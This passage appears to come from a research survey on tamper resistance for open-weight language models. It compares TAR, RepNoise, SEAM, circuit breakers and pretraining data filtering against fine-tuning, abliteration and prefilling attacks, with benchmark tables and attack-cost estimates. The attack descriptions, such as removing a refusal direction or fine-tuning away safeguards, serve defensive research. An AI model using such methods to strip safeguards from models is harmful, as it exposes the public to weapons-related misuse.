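The controls that protect a hosted model, such as restricting access and screening requests, don't work on released weights, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses against harmful fine-tuning by when they act. Some work during fine-tuning, for example by adding safe examples, and others repair the model afterwards. Both kinds require the developer to control the fine-tuning, as a company does when it sells fine-tuning as a service. For a model that people download, only defenses built into the weights before release can help.

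Such a defense could serve two purposes. The first is to prevent accidents. Most people who fine-tune open models mean no harm, but ordinary customization can weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. The second is to stop people who deliberately try to remove the safeguard. This is much harder, because an attacker can try any change to the weights as often as they like and needs only one to work. Even a perfect defense would not stop an attacker with enough computing power to train a model from scratch.

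### Self-destructing models and representation noising

In 2023 Peter Henderson, Eric Mitchell and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models". They borrowed from meta-learning, in which a developer trains a model with its later learning in mind, usually to find starting weights from which it learns new tasks quickly. Henderson and colleagues instead wanted starting weights from which it would learn a harmful task badly. In their experiment, they tried to stop a small, older type of language model from learning a two-way classification task on data about gender bias.

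*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) later adapted this method to Llama-3-8B to compare it with its own, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). After fine-tuning attacks, the adapted model averaged 50.6% on WMDP biology, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model. But its accuracy on the MMLU subjects it was supposed to keep fell from 67.3% to 49.1%. This is weak evidence about the original method, since the researchers who adapted it were building a competing one and had to change it considerably.

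In 2024 Domenic Rosati and colleagues published representation noising (RepNoise), the noise-based method from Che and colleagues' comparison. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which later tested RepNoise, says Rosati and colleagues also noted that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defense. RepNoise prepares the weights without attacking them, whereas TAR attacks the model hundreds of times during training.

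### How TAR works

Several of TAR's designers had worked on the earlier defenses, including Rishub Tamirisa, one of the WMDP researchers. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who wrote the 2022 paper on existential risk, supervised the project. The designers say adversarial training inspired the method, but TAR's simulated attacker alters the model's weights instead of its input.

Training has two stages. In the first, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard that doesn't yet resist tampering. For weapons-related knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call random mapping. It assigns each token its own fixed random vector, whereas RMU used one vector for all tokens. It then trains the model on hazardous text to turn its representation of each token toward that token's vector in every layer. At the same time, ordinary training on harmless text preserves general ability. Random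 mapping alone lowered Llama-3-8B's score on WMDP biology from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. It repeats the following round 750 times:

1. Make a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an attacker would. A step is one update of the weights on one batch of examples. For biology there are six simulated attacks to draw from, which differ in their data and intensity.
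2. At intervals during the attack, test the copy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not trained on. Work out which change to the weights would have left the copy less able to predict that text.
3. Discard the copy. Average the changes from step 2 and add a change that keeps the original model good at harmless text.
4. Apply the total to the original model's weights.

Steps 1 and 2 form the inner loop, and steps 3 and 4 are the outer update. Testing at intervals saves computation because one 64-step attack also serves as a 4-step attack, an 8-step attack and so on. Even so, 750 rounds of 64 steps add up to 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues ran TAR on eight high-end graphics processors, whereas circuit breakers for a model of the same size had taken 20 minutes on one.

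In symbols, the developer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model's weights, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked copy is still bad at hazardous text. $L_{\text{retain}}$ combines the usual language-model loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's representations of it. The two $\lambda$ values weight the two losses. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for retention.

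This resembles the 2017 formula for adversarial training, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. In TAR, the attacker instead minimizes its own fine-tuning loss, and the defender evaluates the result with a different loss.

#### The first-order approximation

The developer needs to know how a small change in the original weights would affect the copy after 64 steps of attack to make the outer update. Tracing this effect exactly would take too much computation for a model with billions of parameters, so Tamirisa and colleagues use the first-order approximation from meta-learning. They write the attacked weights as $\theta'=\theta+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is everything the attack added, and treat $\Delta$ as a constant. Any change to $\theta$ then shifts $\theta'$ by the same amount, so the developer can compute the gradient (the direction in which the loss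 rises fastest) at the attacked weights and use it directly on the original ones.

Suppose a model had just one weight, and each attack step closed 1% of the gap between that weight and the attacker's target value. If the developer raises the weight by 1 before the attack, it will be $0.99^{64}$, or about 0.53, higher after 64 steps. The exact gradient is therefore 0.53 times the approximate one. The approximation gets only the gradient's size wrong here, but with billions of weights it can also get the direction wrong. The main argument for using it anyway is that it seems to work.

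#### Why entropy worked and cross-entropy failed

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning lowers cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Henderson and colleagues had reversed the sign of this loss, so that the defender did well whenever the attacker's loss was high. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training could become unstable. Capping the loss fixed this, but the model then learned to make the attacker's loss jump only during the first few steps of the attack, so the attacker could succeed by continuing to fine-tune.

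They replaced cross-entropy with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, regardless of which one is correct. With only four tokens, giving each 25% produces the highest possible entropy, $\ln 4\approx1.39$, while giving one 97% and the others 1% each produces about 0.17. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum is about 11.76. The defender does best when the attacked copy gives every token equal probability.

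With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps. The resistance also held against attacks longer than those used in training. In one test of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, whereas against an ordinary unlearning method it took fewer than 20 steps to fall to the level at which the knowledge comes back. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that simulating longer attacks made the resistance last longer, so a developer can increase it by using more computation. They support their choice of entropy with these experiments, not with a proof.

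For refusals, the method kept the same structure but used a preference loss (DPO), which is low when the attacked copy still favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

### The designers' results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology and 24 each on chemistry and cybersecurity. Most ran for 500 steps. The table shows percentage accuracy, and post-attack scores are averages over all the attacks. The retained subjects are MMLU subjects largely unrelated to the hazardous field.

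| Field and safeguard | Retained subjects | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, none | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry, none | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
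| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The unprotected model scored 45.5 points above chance on biology. After the attacks, the model with RMU scored 39.9 points above chance, or 88% of the unprotected model's margin, and the model with TAR scored 10.2 points above chance, or 22%. No earlier method had kept the score nearly as low after attack. But TAR lowered general accuracy by 12.6 points on biology and by 10.6 on average across the three fields, compared with about one point for RMU. Reducing the weight on tamper resistance from 4 to 1 recovered much of the loss, bringing general accuracy to 62.5%, with an average biology score of 39.9% after attack.

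Tamirisa and colleagues also ran the second stage without installing a safeguard first. That model scored 47.3% on WMDP biology before any attack and 35.5% after the attacks, so fine-tuning on hazardous material made it worse at the subject. This suggests that a model trained with TAR breaks down under attack rather than slowly relearning the material. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that whenever the WMDP score stays low after an attack, general accuracy is low too. They consider this acceptable because the attacker has to keep the model working.

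It is less acceptable for an innocent user whose data overlaps with the forget set, as they also acknowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated material seems safe. When they trained the biology model on economics texts, its economics accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

Their tests also showed that a model best resists the attacks it was trained against, as adversarial training had shown with images. One class of attack, which fine-tunes in two stages, had broken an earlier version of TAR, leaving it with an average biology score of 58.7%. Adding a short version of the attack to the training set lowered that score to 29.7% and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is encouraging for developers who find a weakness before release, but they can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

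#### Refusals

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned five models on conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, then measured attack success rates on HarmBench. Higher scores are better on MT-Bench, which tests conversational ability.

| Safeguard | MT-Bench | Success rate before tampering | Success rate after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
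| Refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| RepNoise | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |
| R2D2 (adversarially trained) | 6.0 | 25.0% | 78.3% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

Circuit breakers went from the best defense before tampering to the worst after it. TAR was the worst before tampering, with twice the attack success rate of plain refusal training, and its advantage after tampering was only 8.6 points. RepNoise and R2D2 were built on different models, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

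The text of the paper makes TAR look better than the tables do. It gives a success rate after tampering of 61.7% for TAR and above 77% for refusal training, circuit breakers and R2D2. The tables give 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for refusal training, a gap of under 9 points rather than the more than 15 that the text implies.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues first released their study of RepNoise and TAR in December 2024. Xiangyu Qi had led the 2023 work on fine-tuning attacks, and his co-authors on the new study included Nicholas Carlini and Peter Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models. At the time, TAR's designers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests with 28 attacks.

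Qi and colleagues started by repeating three of those attacks with the designers' own code and the released biology model, changing only how the training data was shuffled in each of five runs. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third brought the WMDP score back to about 45%. These results all fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed. But an attacker can repeat a failed attack, and for each attack the best of the five runs brought the score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model.

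Other small changes also made the attacks more successful:

- Running the same attack with a standard, widely used fine-tuning program gave more consistent success than the designers' own program did.
- A modest change to the training schedule turned an attack that sometimes failed into one that always recovered most of the accuracy.
- Fine-tuning only a small adapter instead of all the weights largely broke TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had found this too, but gave it little weight in their claims.
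- Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains nothing the model was supposed to forget, also restored much of the WMDP score.

RepNoise did no better. In some settings, its highest harmfulness score over five runs nearly matched the unprotected model's, and fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues conclude that the information must have remained in the model, as Deeb and Roger had concluded about unlearning.

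The safeguard in the first released version of TAR failed even without an attack. The model scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the standard format, which takes the answer from the probabilities of the four letters. When Qi and colleagues asked the questions in the model's ordinary chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its written answers, it scored above 45%. The second version no longer had this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions, did worse on a wider range of tasks than Tamirisa and colleagues had tested, and complied with some harmful requests that the original Llama-3 would have refused.

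Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR resisted some attacks. In the attacks that failed, the attacker's loss shot up during the first few steps because the updates to the weights were enormous. They suspect that these updates wreck the model. An attacker who keeps early training stable avoids the damage, and the loss then falls smoothly to zero. If they are right, TAR works more by disrupting the start of fine-tuning than by removing knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had found roughly the same fault in reversed cross-entropy.

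#### The designers' reply

In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accept much of this. They traced the chat-format problem to their harmless training data, which contained a lot of material from the forget set. The shuffling problem came from a bug that made a standard software library ignore their random seeds, so their tests reused data orders from training. After they fixed this, the results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run, but the resistance held consistently at 500 steps.

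Tamirisa and colleagues now claim that TAR resists "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning instead of 5,000. Qi and colleagues attacked TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results are compatible with the revised claim. TAR also resisted most of the fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' comparison, which fits the narrower claim.

An average can still hide successful attacks. Suppose that 24 of 26 attacks leave the WMDP score at 28% and the other two raise it to 65%. The average is under 31%, but an attacker would simply use one of the two that worked. Qi and colleagues made this criticism of the original paper. In the revised version, Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR is less reliable against adapters and some unseen training settings, but the headline figure is still an average. Qi and colleagues suggest that designers describe exactly which attacks a safeguard can withstand, as safe makers do. A TL-15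 rating, for example, means only that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools.

### Testing many models in the same way

TamperBench measures worst-case results rather than averages. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with special defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth changed the model's internal representations directly. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging.

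Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they are. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because severe fine-tuning can leave a model that agrees to everything but knows very little. Without this limit, the settings that gave Qwen3-8B its highest harmfulness score also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

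All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score for Llama-3-8B by 0.12, the largest reduction among the defended versions. However, the TAR version's MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was 18%, compared with 45% for the original model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

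Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. TAR reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The defenses did better against a weaker attack limited to 64 steps on mostly harmless data. After some tuning, a defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, though it did much less for Llama-3-8B. Protection against light or accidental tampering therefore looks achievable, at least on some models.

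TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests in general, so it bears only indirectly on TAR's main purpose of keeping weapons-related knowledge out of reach. A model that agrees to help with a weapon may still lack the knowledge needed to do so.

### Attacks that skip the fine-tuning

Attackers who control a model can tamper with it without fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two well-known classes of attack that work this way and need far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Abliteration edits the weights to remove a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing. In prefilling, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

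They tested TAR and SEAM, a 2025 defense that builds on the idea of self-destructing models. SEAM trains the model until the gradients for learning harmful and harmless answers point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning it on harmful material should then also damage its general ability. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on three collections of harmful requests.

| Requests and safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
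|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, refusal training only | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench, refusal training only | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench, refusal training only | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
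| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Kuo and colleagues summarize their results as a rise in success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, with the 16% coming from a smaller model. This summary doesn't fit TAR on HarmBench, where the success rate was 29% before any attack. Their tables also give inconsistent success rates for TAR under abliteration. One lists 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, and another lists 68% and 77% for what should be the same search.

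The researchers counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the edit worked, which exaggerates what a single edit can do. When they picked one variant in advance using separate requests, success against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. With ten variants, the attack recovered 85% of the full effect on average. Ten variants are easy to try, so the weakness is real even if the headline rates are somewhat inflated.

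TAR held up much better than SEAM but again greatly reduced the model's general ability, with MMLU accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for SEAM. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own version of TAR, which simulated only 4 to 16 steps of attack per round instead of 64, so the original recipe might have done better.

TAR and SEAM rest on the assumption that an attacker must teach the model something harmful. Kuo and colleagues argue that the model has usually learned it already in its original training, so the attacker only needs to stop it from refusing. Their argument is strongest for safeguards that protect refusals, which are the ones they tested. TAR's weapons-knowledge version scrambles the model's representations, and removing a refusal direction might not undo that. But RMU also scrambles representations, and Łucki and colleagues recovered all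 of its lost accuracy by removing directions from the activations. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, similarly argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations much more easily.

#### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also propose a fix, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which has the same structure as TAR. During training, the developer simulates the attack by removing the refusal direction at the layer where doing so does the most harm. The developer then measures how well the edited model predicts harmful answers and changes the original weights so that the edited model predicts them less well. A developer can apply ART to an ordinary model or on top of another safeguard.

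On Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding it to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered it from 76% to 55%. However, ART also raised the ordinary model's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 0% to 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. With TAR and ART combined, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. This was the best overall result, but an attacker with the weights would still succeed more often than not by using abliteration.

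Kuo and colleagues list 23 papers on defenses like these, three of them from 2026. Some defenses simulate attacks, as TAR does. Others slow harmful training or make it damage the model, protect the weights and representations that matter most for safety, or change the data used in refusal training. Kuo and colleagues tested five of these defenses, and all five were still vulnerable to abliteration. They conclude that robust protection will require removing the harmful knowledge itself. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep models from learning that knowledge in the first place.

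### Counting steps

Designers usually state a safeguard's strength as the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. In tests by people other than the designers, the best confirmed figure was several hundred.

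TAR's history explains much of this gap. Its designers chose many of their test attacks early and added others when an attack broke an intermediate version. That was sensible, but it meant they stopped work once the defense beat the attacks on their list. Outside testers start from the finished defense and look for attacks that aren't on the list. They also repeat and tune each attack, whereas a designer with limited time may run it once with default settings. Separately, TAR had a software bug that nobody had noticed because the results looked good.

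A step count is still useful for comparing two defenses on the same model with the same attack, but it is a poor measure of what an attack costs, because the cost of a step depends on the model's size, the batch size and whether the attacker trains all the weights or only an adapter. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the price of 10,000 steps on one small model at about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, a safeguard that lasts for 500 steps costs $10 to remove. Five tries at 1,000 steps each, which were enough to beat TAR in Qi and colleagues' tests, would cost $100.

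The step count also leaves out other things an attacker needs. They may need hazardous text to train on, which could be hard to find, although attacks with harmless text have worked against both RMU and TAR. They also need enough skill to work out why an attempt failed and adjust it. But only one person has to succeed, because they can strip the safeguard from an open model and upload the result for everyone else to use for free. Abliteration takes no fine-tuning steps, so a safeguard could withstand many steps of fine-tuning and still offer little protection against it.

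A single score also doesn't show how a model's protection changes during fine-tuning. One model might keep its full protection until step 450 and then lose it, while another loses a little at each step from the start. A test at step 500 could give both the same score, even though the first would be much safer after 100 steps. *TamperTest*, another evaluation framework, records a model's safety and general ability throughout the fine-tuning run and summarizes them in one number, the tamper resistance integral, for comparing models.

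The most important unknown for weapons-related misuse is how resistance changes with model size, because the models that could give real help are far larger than the ones in these experiments. If a model a hundred times larger cost a hundred times as much per step, and the safeguard still failed after 500 steps, the attack would cost about $1,000 instead of $10. But the number of steps might rise or fall with size, and according to the forum post, there was no known rigorous study of this. Hossain and colleagues began to test this on two larger models that had no special defenses. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81.

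## Leaving hazardous data out of pretraining

Unlearning, circuit breakers and TAR all start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material, and fine-tuning restored much of it. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a sign that tools applied after training rarely change a model's knowledge deeply enough. They proposed removing hazardous documents before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token across hundreds of billions of tokens of text. An attacker should then find little to recover.

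A developer filtering pretraining data has to decide what to leave out before paying for the most expensive part of training, and cannot apply the method to a finished model. The text collections are also too large for people to read, so software has to choose which documents to leave out. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper led a team from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute that tried this method in *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared in August 2025 and at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

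### A two-stage filter

The first stage is a keyword search. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model read 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers from the forget set rather than in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and a program flagged every document that contained two or more of them. A keyword search takes so little computation that it can cover the whole collection.

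On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The second stage is meant to return the wrongly flagged documents to the training data. A small language model, trained as a classifier on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it contains the unwanted knowledge. Most of the expert-chosen examples were scientific papers, so the researchers added copies rewritten as news, lectures and exams, which also appear in web text. They set the threshold at about 1%, so the filter can remove a document even when the classifier rates it as probably harmless.

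Running both stages over all the data took a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors. Together with building the filter, this used 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific writing and instructions, so shorter training could not explain a lower score from a filtered model.

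The "strong" filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase (about 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. The table gives percentage scores before any attack. The third column leaves out questions that models could answer from the choices alone, and the cloze test doesn't show the model the choices. General ability is the average of four tests, including MMLU.

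| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | Without shortcut questions | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they beat the 25% expected from guessing by roughly half as much as the unfiltered model did, even with the shortcut questions excluded. To check whether the filtered models scored lower because they were unused to the format, the researchers trained the weakly filtered model and the unfiltered one further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

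Filtering hardly changed general ability. O'Brien and colleagues also tested high-school and college biology separately and found only minor effects, though these subjects are far from the specialist virology and immunology that the keyword list covers. A filter whose flags are wrong more than half the time must remove a lot of legitimate research, and a vaccine researcher might notice a loss that a school-level test would not detect.

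The unfiltered model was also weak for its size, because the researchers had stopped its training early to save computing power for the filtering experiments. It scored 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B scores 72.4% on the same questions. The results therefore don't show how much a model trained on many times more text would learn from the documents a filter misses.

### Fine-tuning the filtered models

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breakers to the unfiltered model, with and without adversarial training on its activations. They left out TAR because it was compute-intensive and delicate to run. Before tampering, filtering and circuit breakers performed about equally well. Circuit breakers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and against prompts containing worked examples, while filtering did slightly better on the cloze test and against automatically generated adversarial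 text.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted a fine-tuning attack for its full length, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards withstood. The attack went through the biology forget set twice, which made the test demanding because that set includes the question writers' own sources. The paper's curves show the average and spread of four attacks, so Qi and colleagues' objection to TAR's averages applies here too.

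Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is probably the clearest evidence that filtering differs from unlearning, because unrelated text can restore knowledge that a model has learned and suppressed, but it can't teach virology. Filtering was less resistant to only one class of tampering, direct changes to the model's activations, which raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. The researchers suspect that this attack triggered a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

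They also tried training models on false biology in addition to filtering. They had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the result into the second phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions but gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone, and it often raised the model's scores on the other tests.

Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anybody able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. The researchers expect data to be harder to get than computing power, since even WMDP's fairly harmless material was expensive to produce and collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise. They leave to future work the question of how much material an attacker would need and of what quality.

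### Supplying the missing information

A model pretrained without hazardous data can still use hazardous information that a user provides. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the summary, so the two defenses complement each other. However, none of the combinations held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the same test.

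An open-weight model connected to a search engine is in much the same position as a model with the summary. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give the model a search tool can also search without it, so the model adds little. That holds for looking up a fact, but it is less convincing for understanding a difficult paper or combining several, where a capable model would help a beginner most. For a hosted model, the same weakness can be an advantage, since a company could connect a filtered model to a restricted database only for users it trusts.

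Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers had removed toxic and generally harmful text from the training data of small models and found that this sometimes made the models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of those models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, and found the filtered one only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and considerably easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training text, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which need no special facts. If so, filtering suits biology and chemistry better than it suits most of the categories in HarmBench, though it would not make a model refuse requests on any subject.

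### What developers have done with the idea

By the time *Deep Ignorance* came out, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result. Outsiders can't tell from such statements whether a company's filter works as well as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

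Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Researchers had not yet established how well this protection survives tampering, or whether the findings from language models apply to biological models.

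Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering more precise by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, the developer hides the flagged tokens, so the model never learns to predict them but still learns from the rest of the page. In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, they found that filtering hurt performance on the unwanted subject more as the models grew. Like Li and colleagues, they suggest that a company could keep a full model for trusted users. The company would not have to pretrain twice, because it can train the missing subject back in at reasonable cost, though they expect this to be expensive for an adversary.

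#### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes, and a model learns from the hazardous documents they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) presents selective gradient masking, a method meant to limit the damage. Before training, the developer reserves some of the model's parameters for the hazardous subject. Text labeled as hazardous can change only those parameters, and the developer deletes them when training ends. Saving a copy before the deletion gives the developer a full model from the same training run.

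Shilov and colleagues tested the method on artificial bilingual text and on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In both tests, it balanced forgetting and general ability better than filtering did. In the bilingual test, very little unlabeled hazardous text leaked into the parameters they meant to keep. They report that the result withstood adversarial fine-tuning, unlike ordinary unlearning. The method uses training computation less efficiently, which is a bigger drawback for a company training a very large model than for researchers training small ones.

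Masking has to happen during pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries a similar approach on finished mixture-of-experts models, which contain separate blocks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Its method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into added experts and then deletes those experts. Gradient masking alone left the model at 68.4% on WMDP biology after the deletion, because it keeps new knowledge out of the original experts but does not remove what they already contain. With the full method, 30.5 to 36.6 points still remained until a separate cleanup step removed them. That step edits a model after it has learned the material, so it needs the same relearning tests that exposed RMU's weaknesses.

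#### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), who did not design the Deep Ignorance filter, tested filtering on models of up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After removing the most medical fifth of the training text, they counted how many tokens of medical papers they had to train each model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried adding suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the reverse direction on some of the removed documents, which made it worse at predicting them.

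| Method | Tokens to recover, 113 million parameters | Tokens to recover, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and barely reduced its general performance. It did somewhat more damage to the model's performance in biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep. On medical exam questions, suppression no longer had an advantage over token filtering by the end of the longest attack.

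The first row is more troubling for filtering. A hundred thousand tokens is about 1/200,000 of the largest model's pretraining data, and the number did not increase with model size. O'Brien and colleagues' models, by contrast, withstood 305 million tokens of further training. The two studies probably measured different things, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style well before it knows enough facts to answer questions about them. Claims of tamper resistance therefore depend heavily on what counts as recovery.

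### Does removing information guarantee slow recovery?

Filtering appeals to researchers partly because it seems clear why it should work. Other safeguards fail because the information is still in the weights, so a model that never learned it should be safe from the same attacks. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged this reasoning in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

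They state the argument in terms of mutual information, the quantity that Deeb and Roger used to define successful unlearning. For an answer $Y$ and something a person can observe about the model, $Z$, it is

$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

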